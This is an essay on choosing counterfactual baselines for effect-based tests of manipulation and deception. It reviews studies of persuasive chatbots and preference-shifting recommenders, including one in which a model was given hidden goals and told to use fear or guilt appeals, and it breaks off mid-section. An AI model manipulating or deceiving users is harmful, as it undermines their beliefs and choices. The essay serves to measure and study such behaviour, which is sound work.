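# Choosing the counterfactual baseline for effect-based definitions of manipulation

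## What an effect-based test of manipulation compares

Manipulation is influence over what a person believes, wants or does that works neither by honest persuasion nor by force. A salesman who plays on a customer's guilt is a familiar example. In recent years the worry has spread to machines: chatbots that talk people into things, and recommender systems, the programs that pick what each user of a platform sees next. An *effect-based test* calls an influence manipulative because of the change it makes in the listener, whatever the speaker aimed at. A change is always a change from something, so such a test needs a *baseline*, an alternative belief or choice with which to compare the listener's actual one. There are five main candidates:

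- the *no-message baseline*: what the listener would believe had the speaker said nothing
- the *neutral-message baseline*: what the listener would believe after a standard, random or balanced message in place of the actual one
- the *best-message baseline*: what the listener would believe after the most accuracy-promoting message the speaker could have sent
- the *full-information baseline*: what the listener would believe knowing all the relevant facts, or simply the truth where there is one
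- the *ideal-deliberation baseline*: what the listener would believe after reasoning well, for long enough, under good conditions

An effect-based test judges whether a message is manipulative by the state it leaves the listener in, whereas a test of aim looks at what the speaker was trying to do. Effect-based tests become more attractive when the speaker foresees every response. Such a speaker can often produce the same belief in several innocent-looking ways, so an investigator has very little evidence to distinguish an intended effect from one the speaker merely foresaw.

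The extreme case is a *superhuman predictor*, an AI system that forecasts a listener's response to each possible message much better than any person could. But ordinary algorithms are also a reason to drop aims from the definition. Most philosophers who work on manipulation require that the manipulator intend to get the target to do something, according to Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*. Algorithms do not seem to intend anything, and their makers may have no manipulative intentions either. In *Manipulative Machines*, Pepp, Sterken and colleagues (2022) tentatively favour changing the concept of manipulation so that it makes better sense of machines.

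*AI Deception* (2025) defines the neighbouring idea of deception by its effects. It counts a signal as deceptive when the signal leads the receiver to a false belief and to actions that benefit the system, whether or not the system intended this. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes a different definition, by Ward and colleagues, which requires that the target accept a false claim and that the deceiver not operate as though the claim were true. Measuring the target cannot establish whether the second condition is met, because that condition concerns the deceiver.

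### The parts of a test

Building an effect-based test takes four decisions: which quantity to measure in the listener, which baseline to set it against, how to measure the distance between the two, and how much distance to allow. Write q for the quantity after the actual message, b for the baseline and d for the distance. The test flags the message when

d(q, b) > τ

where τ is the *tolerance*, the furthest that q may lie from b without a flag.

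The quantity may be a belief, a preference or a choice. For beliefs, it is usually the probability the listener assigns to some claim, called the *prior* before the message and the *posterior* after it. The result of the test can depend heavily on which quantity is used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* notes some evidence that patients choose an operation more often when they hear of a 90% survival rate than when they hear of a 10% fatality rate. Both figures give the same chance of survival, so a test that compares patients' stated probabilities might well find no difference where a test that compares their choices would find a clear one.

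Beliefs can't be observed directly either. Ward and colleagues therefore define belief by behaviour, so that an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it observes the claim to be true, and would act differently if it observed the claim to be false. An experimenter can then test for a belief by changing the conditions and watching how the agent acts. This test can't detect a belief that makes no difference to behaviour.

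Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, worked with preferences instead. They wrote a user's tastes at time t as a list of numbers u_t and the item the user chose as another list x_t, and multiplied the two to get the item's value to that user. Their baseline was a course of preference change that they somewhat trusted, a "safe shift". For the distance they took the items the user actually chose, and added up how much more the user valued them than the same user would have done after the safe shift:

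D = Σ_t E[ x_t · u_t − x_t · u_t^safe ]

By this measure, a user's preferences have shifted a lot if they have come to love videos that would otherwise have bored them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues set no exact tolerance. They treated a large D as a reason to examine the recommender more closely. They accepted that any list of safe shifts would be incomplete, so the measure would count against some harmless systems.

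Subtraction is the obvious way to measure the distance between two probabilities, and the result is easy to read, but the change in odds is another option. Moves from 0.50 to 0.60 and from 0.89 to 0.99 are both 0.10 by subtraction, but the first multiplies the odds by 1.5 and the second by about 12. The odds are probably the better guide for a listener weighing a small risk of disaster.

The tolerance matters because a tolerance of zero would flag almost any message. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) simulated a recommender whose users were assumed to grow keener on whatever they saw. Even a recommender that chose topics at random shifted their preferences somewhat. The method they tested removed the system's incentive to influence preferences, which slowed the drift but didn't stop it. So a system with no incentive to influence preferences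 can still fail an effect-based test. Whether it should fail depends partly on the tolerance and partly on whether the baseline includes the ordinary drift.

It helps to consider the baseline and the distance separately, since either can cause a bad result. This idea comes from research on side effects, the needless damage that an artificial agent may do while pursuing its goal. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) subtracted a penalty β · d(s; s′) from the agent's reward, where s is the actual state of the world, s′ is the baseline state, d is the distance between them and β is a weight. The weight acts roughly like a tolerance, but it scales the penalty instead of setting a cut-off, so the agent will break eggs to make an omelette but will walk around a vase that stands in the shortest path.

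One of the distances they tried reached its maximum after any irreversible act, so the agent received the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. No choice of baseline fixed this. A test of manipulation would have the same fault if it recorded only whether the listener's mind had changed, not by how much.

### Reference and standard

A baseline can serve as a *reference*, which is what would have happened otherwise, or as a *standard*, which is what the listener ought to believe, or would believe if things went well.

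Philosophers met this distinction earlier in the debate about coercion. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they refuse, so identifying one requires a baseline for "worse off". Robert Nozick separated the normally expected course of events from the morally required one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* reports that Alan Wertheimer considered several baselines useful, with the choice depending on what is at issue. On his analysis, however, deciding when coercion is wrongful requires a moral baseline. Something similar seems right for manipulation. A reference is enough to measure how much difference the speaker made, but it does not by itself show that the difference was bad.

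The no-message and neutral-message baselines normally serve as references. Full information, ideal deliberation and the best message normally serve as standards. The best message is a standard because, although the speaker could have sent it, using it doesn't require assuming that the speaker otherwise would have. These are only the usual roles. A hospital that regards its own leaflet as the correct account of a treatment, for example, is using a neutral message as a standard.

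Researchers can easily start with a baseline that serves as a standard and end with one that serves as a reference. The ideal that Carroll, Dragan and colleagues first described is a standard. In it, the user is "omniscient", with access to all content and the ability to process it, and fully controls how their own preferences develop. No data on such users exist, so the researchers substituted a reference, the preferences that a user would develop with a random recommender. The substitution is reasonable as engineering, but it changes what the result means, because a user's preferences may stay close to those a random feed would have produced and still be far from those of a well-informed person.

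The two jobs give rise to two forms of test. One measures how far the message moved the listener, or more generally how far the posterior lies from a single baseline, and it is the formula above. The other measures whether the message moved the listener further from where they should be. It needs a reference r and a standard s together, and it flags the message when

d(q, s) − d(r, s) > τ

with τ at zero if any worsening at all is to count. Under this second formula a speaker may move a listener as far as they like, provided the movement is toward the standard.

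Side-effects research involves a similar choice. The measure in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) penalizes any change in what the agent could later achieve, including gains. The relative reachability measure of Krakovna and colleagues penalizes only losses, meaning states of the world that have become harder to reach than they would be from the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this choice is independent of the others.

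### One patient, five baselines

Suppose a patient is deciding on a treatment, and the quantity being compared is the probability she assigns to its working. After her doctor talks to her, that probability is 0.65. Suppose also that we somehow know what it would have been under each of the five baselines, and that the tolerance is 0.10.

| Baseline | Her probability | Distance from 0.65 | Result |
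|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 0.40 | 0.25 | flagged |
| Neutral message (a standard leaflet) | 0.60 | 0.05 | passes |
| Best message | 0.78 | 0.13 | flagged |
| Full information | 0.80 | 0.15 | flagged |
| Ideal deliberation | 0.70 | 0.05 | passes |

The message fails under three baselines and passes under two. It fails against no message because the doctor moved her too far, but against the best message and full information because the doctor did not move her far enough. Passing the no-message test requires leaving her at 0.50 or below, and passing the full-information test requires bringing her to at least 0.70, so nothing the doctor could say would pass both. If we leave out the no-message baseline, only a posterior of 0.70 passes all four of the others.

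Adjusting the tolerance does little to bring the five baselines into agreement. They give different results for this message at every tolerance from 0.05 up to just short of 0.25. Below 0.05 all of them flag it, and at 0.25 or above none does.

A second form of the test keeps no message as the baseline but counts only movement away from a standard, here 0.80. Silence would have left her 0.40 short of the standard and the doctor's message left her 0.15 short, so the message passes, although the first form of the test flagged it using the same baseline and numbers. If the baseline is instead the best message, which would have left her only 0.02 short, the doctor's message is worse by 0.13 and fails. "Manipulative relative to no message" is therefore a definite claim only if one also states which form of the test is in use and, for the second form, what the standard is.

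### The trouble with the starting point

In practice, the most convenient baseline is a sixth one, the listener's own initial state, because an experimenter can ask people what they think, show them the message and ask again.

Side-effects researchers had already found the flaw in using the starting state as a baseline. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated restaurant in which a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt toward a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, nothing can restore the starting state. An agent that loses reward for departures from that state therefore takes the dish off the belt, although it could reach its own goal just as quickly without touching the food. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* gives a simpler example, in which the same baseline penalizes the movement of a clock's hands. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tried initial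 preferences as a safe shift, but called the proposal "very crude" and warned that a recommender that blindly optimized for it would act to keep its users' preferences static.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) surveys existing definitions of manipulation and sorts them along four axes. *Incentives* concern whether influencing people would raise the system's reward in training. *Intent* concerns whether the system behaves as though it were reasoning or planning toward that influence. *Covertness* is how far people are unaware of what the system is doing to them, and *harm* is whether the influence leaves them worse off.

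The survey found problems both with requiring intent and with leaving it out. Some proposed definitions count an action as intended if the system had alternatives and none had higher expected utility for it. Applying these definitions generally requires knowing the system's utility function and its model of the world, which nobody can simply read off a language model. Without an intent requirement, a system that tries actions at random while learning might take a covert and harmful action once, by accident, and have it count as manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues thought this was too broad.

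The survey raised the baseline problem in its discussion of harm, where it adopted a counterfactual account on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. Applying this account requires specifying what "without it" means. Some earlier work had used the person's initial state as the baseline, so that any significant change counted as manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues objected that people change even when nobody manipulates them, and that many changes are good, as when a news recommender keeps its readers informed. They also considered the stricter proposal to count all intentional influence as manipulative, and gave the counterexample of a program that orders maths exercises so that pupils learn more. Such a program would be useless if it did not change what pupils believe.

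The alternative in 2023 was to estimate how people would have changed "naturally". The survey was cautious about this too, because people's views might become more polarized without the system, and a test using that baseline would treat the polarized outcome as the safe one. It was also unclear whether having no recommender meant a random feed, a reverse-chronological one, a competitor's product or no platform at all.

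Experimenters still have to choose a baseline. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) compared conversations with a chatbot against flip cards. On health topics, participants who talked to a version of the model that the researchers had not explicitly steered were less likely to strengthen their belief than participants who used the cards. This result shows how the model's effect differed from that of the cards, but it doesn't show what participants would have believed with neither.

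## Comparing with no message

The no-message baseline is attractive mainly because it holds speakers responsible only for the difference they made. Suppose a man is 90% sure that a useless supplement will cure his cold, and a pharmacist's remarks lower his confidence to 70%. He is still badly wrong, but less so than before he met her, so it would be odd to say that she manipulated him into his error.

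The baseline also suits experiments. Researchers can split people at random into two groups, send the message to only one, and ask both the same questions. They don't have to decide what the perfect message would have contained, or imagine a listener who knows everything.

If p is the listener's probability without the message and q, as before, the probability after it, the simplest form of the test flags the message when

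|q − p| > τ

Comparing with no message counts every change in the listener alike, so the definitions below add a standard, either the truth or the listener's own interests, and count only changes for the worse by that standard.

### Harm and the default action

There is also a philosophical argument for the baseline. If manipulation is partly a matter of harming people through their beliefs, it makes sense to measure it as Carroll, Chan and colleagues measured harm, by comparison with how the person would have fared without the action. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, call this counterfactual account the most widely accepted definition of harm and turn it into a formula:

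h = E[ max(0, U_default − U_actual) ]

Here U_actual is how well off the person is after the agent's action, and U_default is how well off they would have been if the agent had taken some default action instead. The maximum means only losses count, so one person's gain cannot cancel another's loss.

Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. With either treatment 80% of patients survive, but 10% of those who take the second die when they would have lived without it.

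Two messages can produce the same average gain in true belief even if only one of them misleads people. Suppose half of an audience would believe the truth without a message. One message convinces 60% of the audience, chosen at random, of the truth and has no effect on the rest. Another convinces 80% of the truth and 20% of a falsehood, whatever they would otherwise have believed. A trial comparing each message with no message would find a 30-point gain from both. It would not show that 10% of the audience believed the falsehood because of the second message and would otherwise have believed the truth.

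To find that tenth, researchers would need to know how the same person responds with and without the message, but they can observe only one of those responses. Richens and colleagues rely on a causal model instead. Using one for the drug aripiprazole, with a zero dose as the default, they found that a lower dose could cut expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the drug's effect. A test of manipulation would need a comparable model of the listener. Without one, researchers can measure average effects well by withholding the message, but they learn little about individuals.

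The formula also requires someone to choose the default, and Richens and colleagues don't assume that it is always inaction. On their account, a doctor who breaks clinical guidelines by leaving a patient untreated has harmed the patient, because the default was treatment, while a passer-by who does the same has only failed to benefit the patient, because the default was doing nothing. They offer no general method for picking the default, and they regard questions about harm as ambiguous until someone has picked one. The no-message baseline makes silence the default for speakers, so a speaker who stays silent will always pass, because no action is harmful compared with itself.

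### Regret as a measure of deception

In *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024) applied much the same comparison to deception. In their example, Sam is selling a house and tells Luca about some of its features. Luca then decides whether to sign up for a viewing. To decide, Luca updates prior beliefs using what Sam says and a guess about how Sam chooses what to say, then takes whichever action looks best.

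The researchers did not want to judge Sam by whether each sentence was true. Sam can't describe the whole house, so some omissions are inevitable. A true statement can mislead, and a false one can bring a misinformed buyer closer to the truth. They measured Luca's *regret* instead. Sam has deceived Luca if Luca does worse than someone acting on Luca's prior beliefs would have done. If Luca does better, Sam is "altruistic", and if it makes no difference, Sam is neutral. (The printed equation subtracts in the opposite order, which would make helpful speakers deceptive, so it is safer to go by the definition in words.)

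What "worse" means depends on the reward the researcher chooses for the listener. *Task regret* concerns how Luca's decision turns out, and *belief regret* concerns how accurate Luca's beliefs are.

To find out whether the definition matches what people call deceptive, Abdulhai and colleagues showed 50 people ten random interactions from each of three scenarios, or 1,500 interactions in all. The participants rated the deceptiveness of each on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers then calculated how well several measures correlated with these ratings:

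| Scenario | Task regret | Belief regret | Combined | GPT-4's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling a house | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Nutrition advice | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Small talk between colleagues | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

The combined measure did best in every scenario, well ahead of GPT-4, a language model that rated the same interactions. It was likely to beat belief regret and task regret alone, because the researchers used regression to learn how to combine the two. Belief regret did better than task regret in every scenario, so the participants seem to have cared more about the speaker's effect on the listener's beliefs than about the outcome. Even a correlation of 0.70 leaves about half of the variation in the ratings unexplained, and a correlation of 0.37 leaves most of it unexplained.

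The study is decent evidence that people judge deception partly by its effects. It is much weaker evidence for using silence as the baseline, because the researchers tested no other baseline. Regret measured against a neutral message might have matched the ratings just as well. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) have since proposed belief misalignment, a different metric for dialogue.

### Signals that mislead

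Philosophers and biologists arrived at a similar comparison because they wanted to describe deception among animals that have no intentions to speak of. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in a 2010 book, used games in which a sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver sees only the signal and then acts. As Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, explain, Skyrms measured what a signal M tells the receiver about a state S by how much it changes the probability of S:

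log₂( P(S | M) / P(S) )

P(S) is the probability before the signal, so the comparison is with the prior. The result is positive when the signal makes the state more probable and negative when it makes it less probable. For Skyrms, a signal misleads if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. A misleading signal is deceptive if the sender sends it systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense.

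Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, object that a signal can raise the probability of a false state without misleading anyone. Suppose a ball is under one of three cups, and you lift the third cup and find nothing. The probability that the ball is under each of the other two rises from 1/3 to 1/2. One of those two is empty, so the probability of a false state has gone up, even though you have learned something. Fallis and Lewis would instead call a signal misleading if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall.

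Philosophers disagree about how to measure overall accuracy, and the choice of measure can decide the result. A commenter on *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, an online essay about this literature, imagined someone searching for an object that is equally likely to be north, south, east or west. Two thirds of witnesses are helpful and one third want to hinder the search. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness says "south". The searcher now gives south a probability of 2/3 and north 1/3, up from 1/4 each, and walks the wrong way.

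The logarithmic rule depends only on the probability of the true state, which has risen from 1/4 to 1/3, so by that rule the lie has made the searcher better informed. The Brier rule adds up the squared errors for all four directions, and against the same baseline that total has grown from 0.75 to about 0.89.

Skyrms's definition also uses two baselines. It compares the receiver's beliefs with the prior, but the players' payoffs with what they would get if the receiver knew the truth. In one of Fallis and Lewis's games, a sender who misleads the receiver gets 4, which is more than the 0 it would get if the receiver knew the truth but less than the 12 it would get from an uninformative signal. Fallis and Lewis conclude that Skyrms's definition can count an accident as deception.

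### When silence is an answer

Withholding a message can itself change what the listener believes. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 20% chance that a used car has had a crash, and asks the seller. Sellers of sound cars say "no" 90% of the time, sellers of crashed cars say "no" 30% of the time, and the rest don't reply. A buyer who knows this will put the chance of a crash at about 64% after silence and about 8% after a "no". If the car has crashed, a seller who says "no" lowers the buyer's estimate by 12 points compared with the prior, but by 56 points compared with silence.

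*Propositional content in signals* (Skyrms and Barrett, 2019) treats the absence of a firefly's flash as a signal, the "null signal". What silence conveys depends on when other speakers stay silent, just as what a word conveys depends on when they use it. *Comment on "Deception as Cooperation"* summarizes a related argument by the philosopher Manolo Martínez against judging single signals apart from the code they belong to.

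The best reply is to remove the whole exchange, not just the speaker's half. Shea and colleagues do this by defining their baseline as the average payoff when the receiver does as well as possible without responding to any signals. In an experiment, the control group would be people who never got to ask a question, rather than people whose questions went unanswered.

Under this revision, silence can also fail the test, as when the owner of a car in good condition says nothing and lets a nervous buyer assume it has faults.

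### The belief that would have come later

Even when silence conveys nothing, the listener's prior belief may be the wrong comparison, because people go on learning. Abdulhai and colleagues describe their baseline as a listener who never interacted with the speaker, but their formula holds the listener's initial belief fixed at every step.

Suppose a house has damp, and Luca thinks there is a 30% chance that it does. Sam spends three weeks being charming and reassuring, and Luca still thinks 30%. Without Sam, Luca would have hired a surveyor and reached 90%. Sam has had no effect relative to Luca's prior, but has lowered Luca's estimate by 60 percentage points relative to what it would have been by then without Sam.

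An experimenter can deal with this by questioning the control group at the same late date as everyone else, instead of relying on answers from before the conversation. This takes longer, and over months both groups will hear so much from other people that the speaker's effect becomes harder to detect. Resetting the baseline at each turn of the conversation would be more convenient, but a speaker could then influence the listener greatly through a series of small steps, none of which counts as manipulation by itself.

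### Listeners who were already wrong

The man in the earlier example is 90% sure that the supplement will cure his cold. If a shop assistant who knows it won't work sells it to him without saying anything, the man's belief does not change, so the assistant passes the test at any tolerance.

Richens and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a set of golf clubs. Bob would be happier if Alice gave him her clubs, but she does not harm him by keeping them, because she owes him nothing. If Alice were a clerk in a golf shop and Bob had already paid for the clubs, she would harm him by keeping them. Fallis and Lewis similarly distinguish deceiving people from keeping them in the dark, though they note that some researchers count it as deception to prevent someone from becoming better informed.

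This seems a good defence of the shop assistant but a poor one of a doctor or an AI system that people consult for information. When a speaker has a duty to inform, disclosure is the default, so the baseline is disclosure rather than silence.

A speaker can also avoid being classed as manipulative under this baseline by helping the listener a little while deceiving her. Suppose a broker truthfully warns a client that the fund she was about to buy is a fraud, then misleads her into buying one with very high fees. She is better off than if the broker had said nothing, so the broker counts as altruistic under the regret definition. Testing each claim separately would detect the deception, since the client's beliefs about fees became less accurate. This works less well when a single signal both informs and harms.

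Female *Photuris* fireflies copy the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that come. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* gives an example with invented species, in which a patch of forest holds a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and nothing with probability 1/2. Once males have adapted to the mimicry, a flash raises the probability of a mate to 2/3 and of a predator to 1/3. A predator's flash therefore doubles the probability of the true state, which is that a predator is there.

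The flash rules out one false possibility and leaves the odds between the others unchanged, as lifting the empty cup does. Fallis and Lewis therefore accepted that the mimic, though sneaky, does not mislead the male. In a later paper, *Animal deception and the content of signals*, they offered a new account of what signals mean, under which the mimic does mislead him. Skyrms and Barrett also appeal to meaning, but they take a signal's content from the situations in which sender and receiver have common interests. The flash therefore means "receptive *Photinus* female", and the predator's flash is false.

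Both replies use something besides the change in the listener's beliefs. Task regret gives the expected result without any theory of meaning. Skyrms and Barrett suppose that a male who saw no flash would not approach, so a male acting on his prior would have survived. But task regret also flags honest advice that happens to turn out badly.

### The waiting rival

Suppose two campaigners are each ready to spread the same false story if the other does not, and one of them spreads it. If she had kept quiet, the other would have misled the same people, so her message made no difference to what they believe. The other campaigner said nothing, so the test finds no manipulation by either of them, even though the listeners believe a falsehood.

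Philosophers call this the preemption problem. In Richens and colleagues' version, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have. Their solution is to measure *path-specific harm*, which counts only some of the routes by which an action affects a person. They imagine that Alice does not rob Bob, but hold Eve's behaviour as it actually was, so Eve does not rob him either. Bob would then keep his clubs, so Alice has harmed him. The same method flags the campaigner, because her listeners would have kept their original beliefs if both campaigners had stayed quiet.

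But excluding the rival is not always right. Richens and colleagues describe a thief who steals $1 from Bob and thereby prevents a better thief from stealing $2. They compare this with someone who shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. The two cases have the same causal structure, but most people would probably say that the thief harmed Bob and be less sure that the shooter harmed the captive. Richens and colleagues conclude that direct harm and total harm are separate questions, and that the causal model can't settle which one matters.

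Persuasion raises the same choice. Suppose a treatment has a 50% chance of working and a patient believes exactly that. An enthusiast raises her estimate to 70%, which stops her from listening to a fraud who would have raised it to 90%. The enthusiast's direct effect was to make her belief 20 points less accurate, but the total effect was to make it 20 points more accurate than it would have been without the enthusiast. The direct effect is probably the better guide to whether the enthusiast manipulated her, and the total effect to whether she was lucky to meet the enthusiast first. When many persuaders compete for the same listener, a test based on total effects could clear nearly all of them of manipulation.

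## Comparing with a neutral message

Some speakers have to say something. A surgeon whose patient asks about the risks of an operation has to describe them somehow, and a video platform has to put something at the top of the screen. Refusing to answer would probably alarm the patient, so her reaction to silence is a poor baseline for judging the effect of the surgeon's words. It seems fairer to compare those words with an ordinary description of the same risks. If patients who hear the ordinary description are just as worried, the worry comes from the operation rather than the surgeon's wording.

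Formally, only the baseline differs from the no-message test. Write m₀ for the ordinary message and b(m₀) for the probability the listener would assign after receiving it. The test flags the actual message when

|q − b(m₀)| > τ

This comparison excludes the effects that both messages would have. Any account of an operation makes people think about complications, and any ten-minute conversation takes up ten minutes of attention. If the baseline were silence, all of these effects would count against the surgeon.

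"Ordinary" can mean several things. A hospital might use its standard leaflet as the baseline, a platform might use a random item from its catalogue, and a broadcaster might use a programme that gives both sides equal time. A standard leaflet can be one-sided, and a random item usually is, so these messages may leave the same listener with quite different beliefs.

Another argument concerns what people would otherwise have heard. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) conclude that whether persuasive AI could leave citizens better informed depends on what it displaces. Much existing political advocacy is selective or misleading. A chatbot that gets one claim in ten wrong could therefore be an improvement for someone who would otherwise have read a campaign leaflet. Silence would be the wrong baseline for that person, because they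 were unlikely to have received no message at all.

### A chatbot against six cards

Researchers at Google DeepMind used roughly this kind of baseline in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They tested the company's own model, Gemini 3 Pro, in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, finance and health.

Participants first gave their view of a policy, a pair of investment funds or a pair of food supplements on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third of them then read six cards. The others talked for at least five exchanges to a model that the researchers had given a hidden goal of moving them toward one side. In half of these conversations, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other half, they specified no techniques and told it not to deceive anyone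 or invent misinformation. Everyone then gave their view again and had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or staking a small bonus on the fund they preferred.

The researchers scored belief change according to where a participant started. Someone who leaned toward the goal, or was exactly neutral, counted as "strengthened" after moving at least half the remaining distance to the goal's end of the scale. Someone who leaned the other way counted as "flipped" after crossing the midpoint.

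The cards were all one-sided, so they were not neutral in the everyday sense. On policy, all six argued for the side that the researchers had picked for that participant. In finance, three cards praised one fund and three criticised its rival, and the health cards did the same with reviews from supposed focus groups. The results therefore show how much more the model moved people than one-sided reading did. Balanced cards would presumably have moved people less, so the model's lead over them would probably have been larger.

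The counts in the study's appendices give the following shares of people whose belief strengthened:

| Domain | Cards | Model not told to manipulate | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 312 of 666 (47%) | 377 of 684 (55%) | 371 of 660 (56%) |
| Finance | 99 of 588 (17%) | 269 of 645 (42%) | 316 of 644 (49%) |
| Health | 315 of 546 (58%) | 300 of 600 (50%) | 333 of 567 (59%) |

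The researchers reported these results as odds ratios. In finance, the odds of strengthening were 316 to 328 with the model they had told to manipulate and 99 to 489 with the cards, which gives an odds ratio of 4.76. The share of people who showed strengthening was 49% with the model and 17% with the cards, a little under three times as high, so the odds ratio does not mean that nearly five times as many people did. The odds ratios were 1.46 for policy and 1.04 for health.

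The model's odds ratio for strengthening beliefs was far higher in finance than in the other two domains, but the share of people whose beliefs it strengthened was lower. The odds ratio was large because the finance cards strengthened so few people's beliefs. The researchers noted that the strength of the cards could explain part of the difference between domains. It can't explain all of it, because the finance result for flipped beliefs was high by both measures. After talking to the model instructed to manipulate, 65% of people flipped, compared with 35% after reading the cards. Shares are not perfectly comparable across domains either, since moving imaginary money between funds is a different act from preferring one sleeping pill to another.

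The health experiments show how much can depend on the baseline. The model without the manipulative instructions looks less influential than the cards, which were a few paragraphs of invented reviews. It strengthened fewer people's beliefs than the cards did (odds ratio 0.73, 95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.93). Fewer people flipped as well (41% against 46%), though that difference could be due to chance.

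When the baseline is each participant's own starting belief, 497 of the 1,084 people who had these health conversations (46%) moved far enough in the direction the model was pushing to count. Of these, 300 strengthened their belief and 197 flipped. With the cards, 549 of 1,051 (52%) moved that far. The conversations therefore often shifted beliefs from where people started, but did so less often than the cards. Someone could quote the odds ratio to reassure the public or the 46% to alarm them.

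A few of the 497 would probably have moved even with no message, because the researchers asked them twice and counted a participant who went from 49 to 50 as flipped. Every group in the study read a message, so there is no way to subtract those people.

It is also unclear whether the model was weak on health or the health cards were strong. The researchers suggested that the focus-group reviews on the health cards may have appealed to people more than the analysts' opinions and search summaries on the other cards. They also thought the model's safety guardrails on health topics might have made it a duller partner. In conversations without manipulative instructions, participants did find it more repetitive on health, and they rated its knowledge at 2.8 out of 5 on health and 4.3 on policy. Either explanation would produce the same odds ratio. A group that read a second, plainer set of cards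 would have helped separate them.

The comparison with cards also gives similar results for two different versions of the model. The researchers used another language model to look for manipulative techniques in the responses on policy. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses when the researchers had asked the original model to use them, and in 8.8% when they had not. Yet 56% of people strengthened their belief in one case and 55% in the other. An effect-based test should give this result, because a technique affects the outcome only if it changes the listener's belief. A developer deciding whether to release the model would probably still want to know about the techniques.

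People's actions changed along with their beliefs only in some cases. In finance, 60% to 62% of those who talked to the model staked some of their bonus on their chosen investments, compared with 52% of those who read cards. In health, the model had no detectable effect on whether people gave up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. With the same six cards as the baseline, the same message could therefore count as manipulative if the test measures beliefs but not if it measures choices.

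Results in India differed from results in the UK or the US on 22 of 24 comparisons. These comparisons pooled the card readers with the people who talked to the model, so they don't show whether the model's lead over the cards was larger or smaller in India.

### Controls in other trials

Other recent trials of AI persuasion used different controls, and their headline numbers answer different questions as a result.

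Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, and most then had a persuasive conversation with one of 19 language models. The control group had no persuasive conversation, which is close to a no-message baseline, so the main results measure the effect of having such a conversation at all.

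Two of the experiments also included a group that read a 200-word persuasive message written by the same model that held the conversations. Conversation moved people 2.94 points further than the message with GPT-4o (41% more) and 3.60 points further with GPT-4.5 (52% more). These figures imply that the message alone moved people by about 7 points. A conversation with either model therefore moved people about 10 points more than no persuasion did, but only about 3 or 4 points more than the message did.

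This helps in interpreting the Google DeepMind results. If one-sided text has most of the effect of a one-sided conversation, comparing the two leaves out most of the model's influence. The proportion may well be different for supplements and investment funds, but it is unlikely to be tiny.

In the 2026 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues had the control group chat with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. This chat works like a placebo in a drug trial, because both groups talk to a chatbot and so the experience of chatting can't explain the difference between them. For beliefs about a policy, however, it is still a no-message control, because the control group hears nothing about the policy.

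These trials also had human persuaders working toward the same goal as the AI, so the same AI conversations have several comparisons. In the first of the trials the AI's lead was as follows:

| Comparison | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|
| A chat about an unrelated topic | about 13 |
| Ordinary crowd workers | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 |

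With a tolerance of 5 points, the AI would fail against any of the first three baselines and pass against the debaters. The AI and its listeners are the same in every row, and only the choice of who counts as an ordinary persuader changes. The debaters included four world champions, had about eight hours of paid research time and chose the issues themselves, so few people would call what they wrote an ordinary message. But a political party that would otherwise have hired such people might reasonably say that the debaters are the relevant comparison for its own campaign.

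A well-chosen control can also show which feature of a message causes its effect. In a later trial, Hackenburg and colleagues limited some of the AI systems to roughly the debaters' message length and reply speed. Against debaters who had since had extra coaching, the AI's lead fell from 4.1 points to zero. The limited systems made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, while the unlimited ones made about 37. This is fairly good evidence that the AI's advantage came from how much information it could give people, although the limits changed length and speed together.

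The same approach would suit a test of manipulation. If someone suspects that a message works by frightening people, the best m₀ is a version with the same facts and length but without the frightening passages. The difference in the two messages' effects is then the effect of the fear. This control doesn't need to be strictly neutral, as long as it differs from the actual message only in the suspected feature. It is less useful when nobody knows which feature to suspect.

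Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used a quiz, which has the advantage of correct answers, in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. In their first experiment, 888 people answered ten two-option questions for money. Of these, 180 worked alone, 354 had a human persuader and 354 had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Persuaders were randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer on each question.

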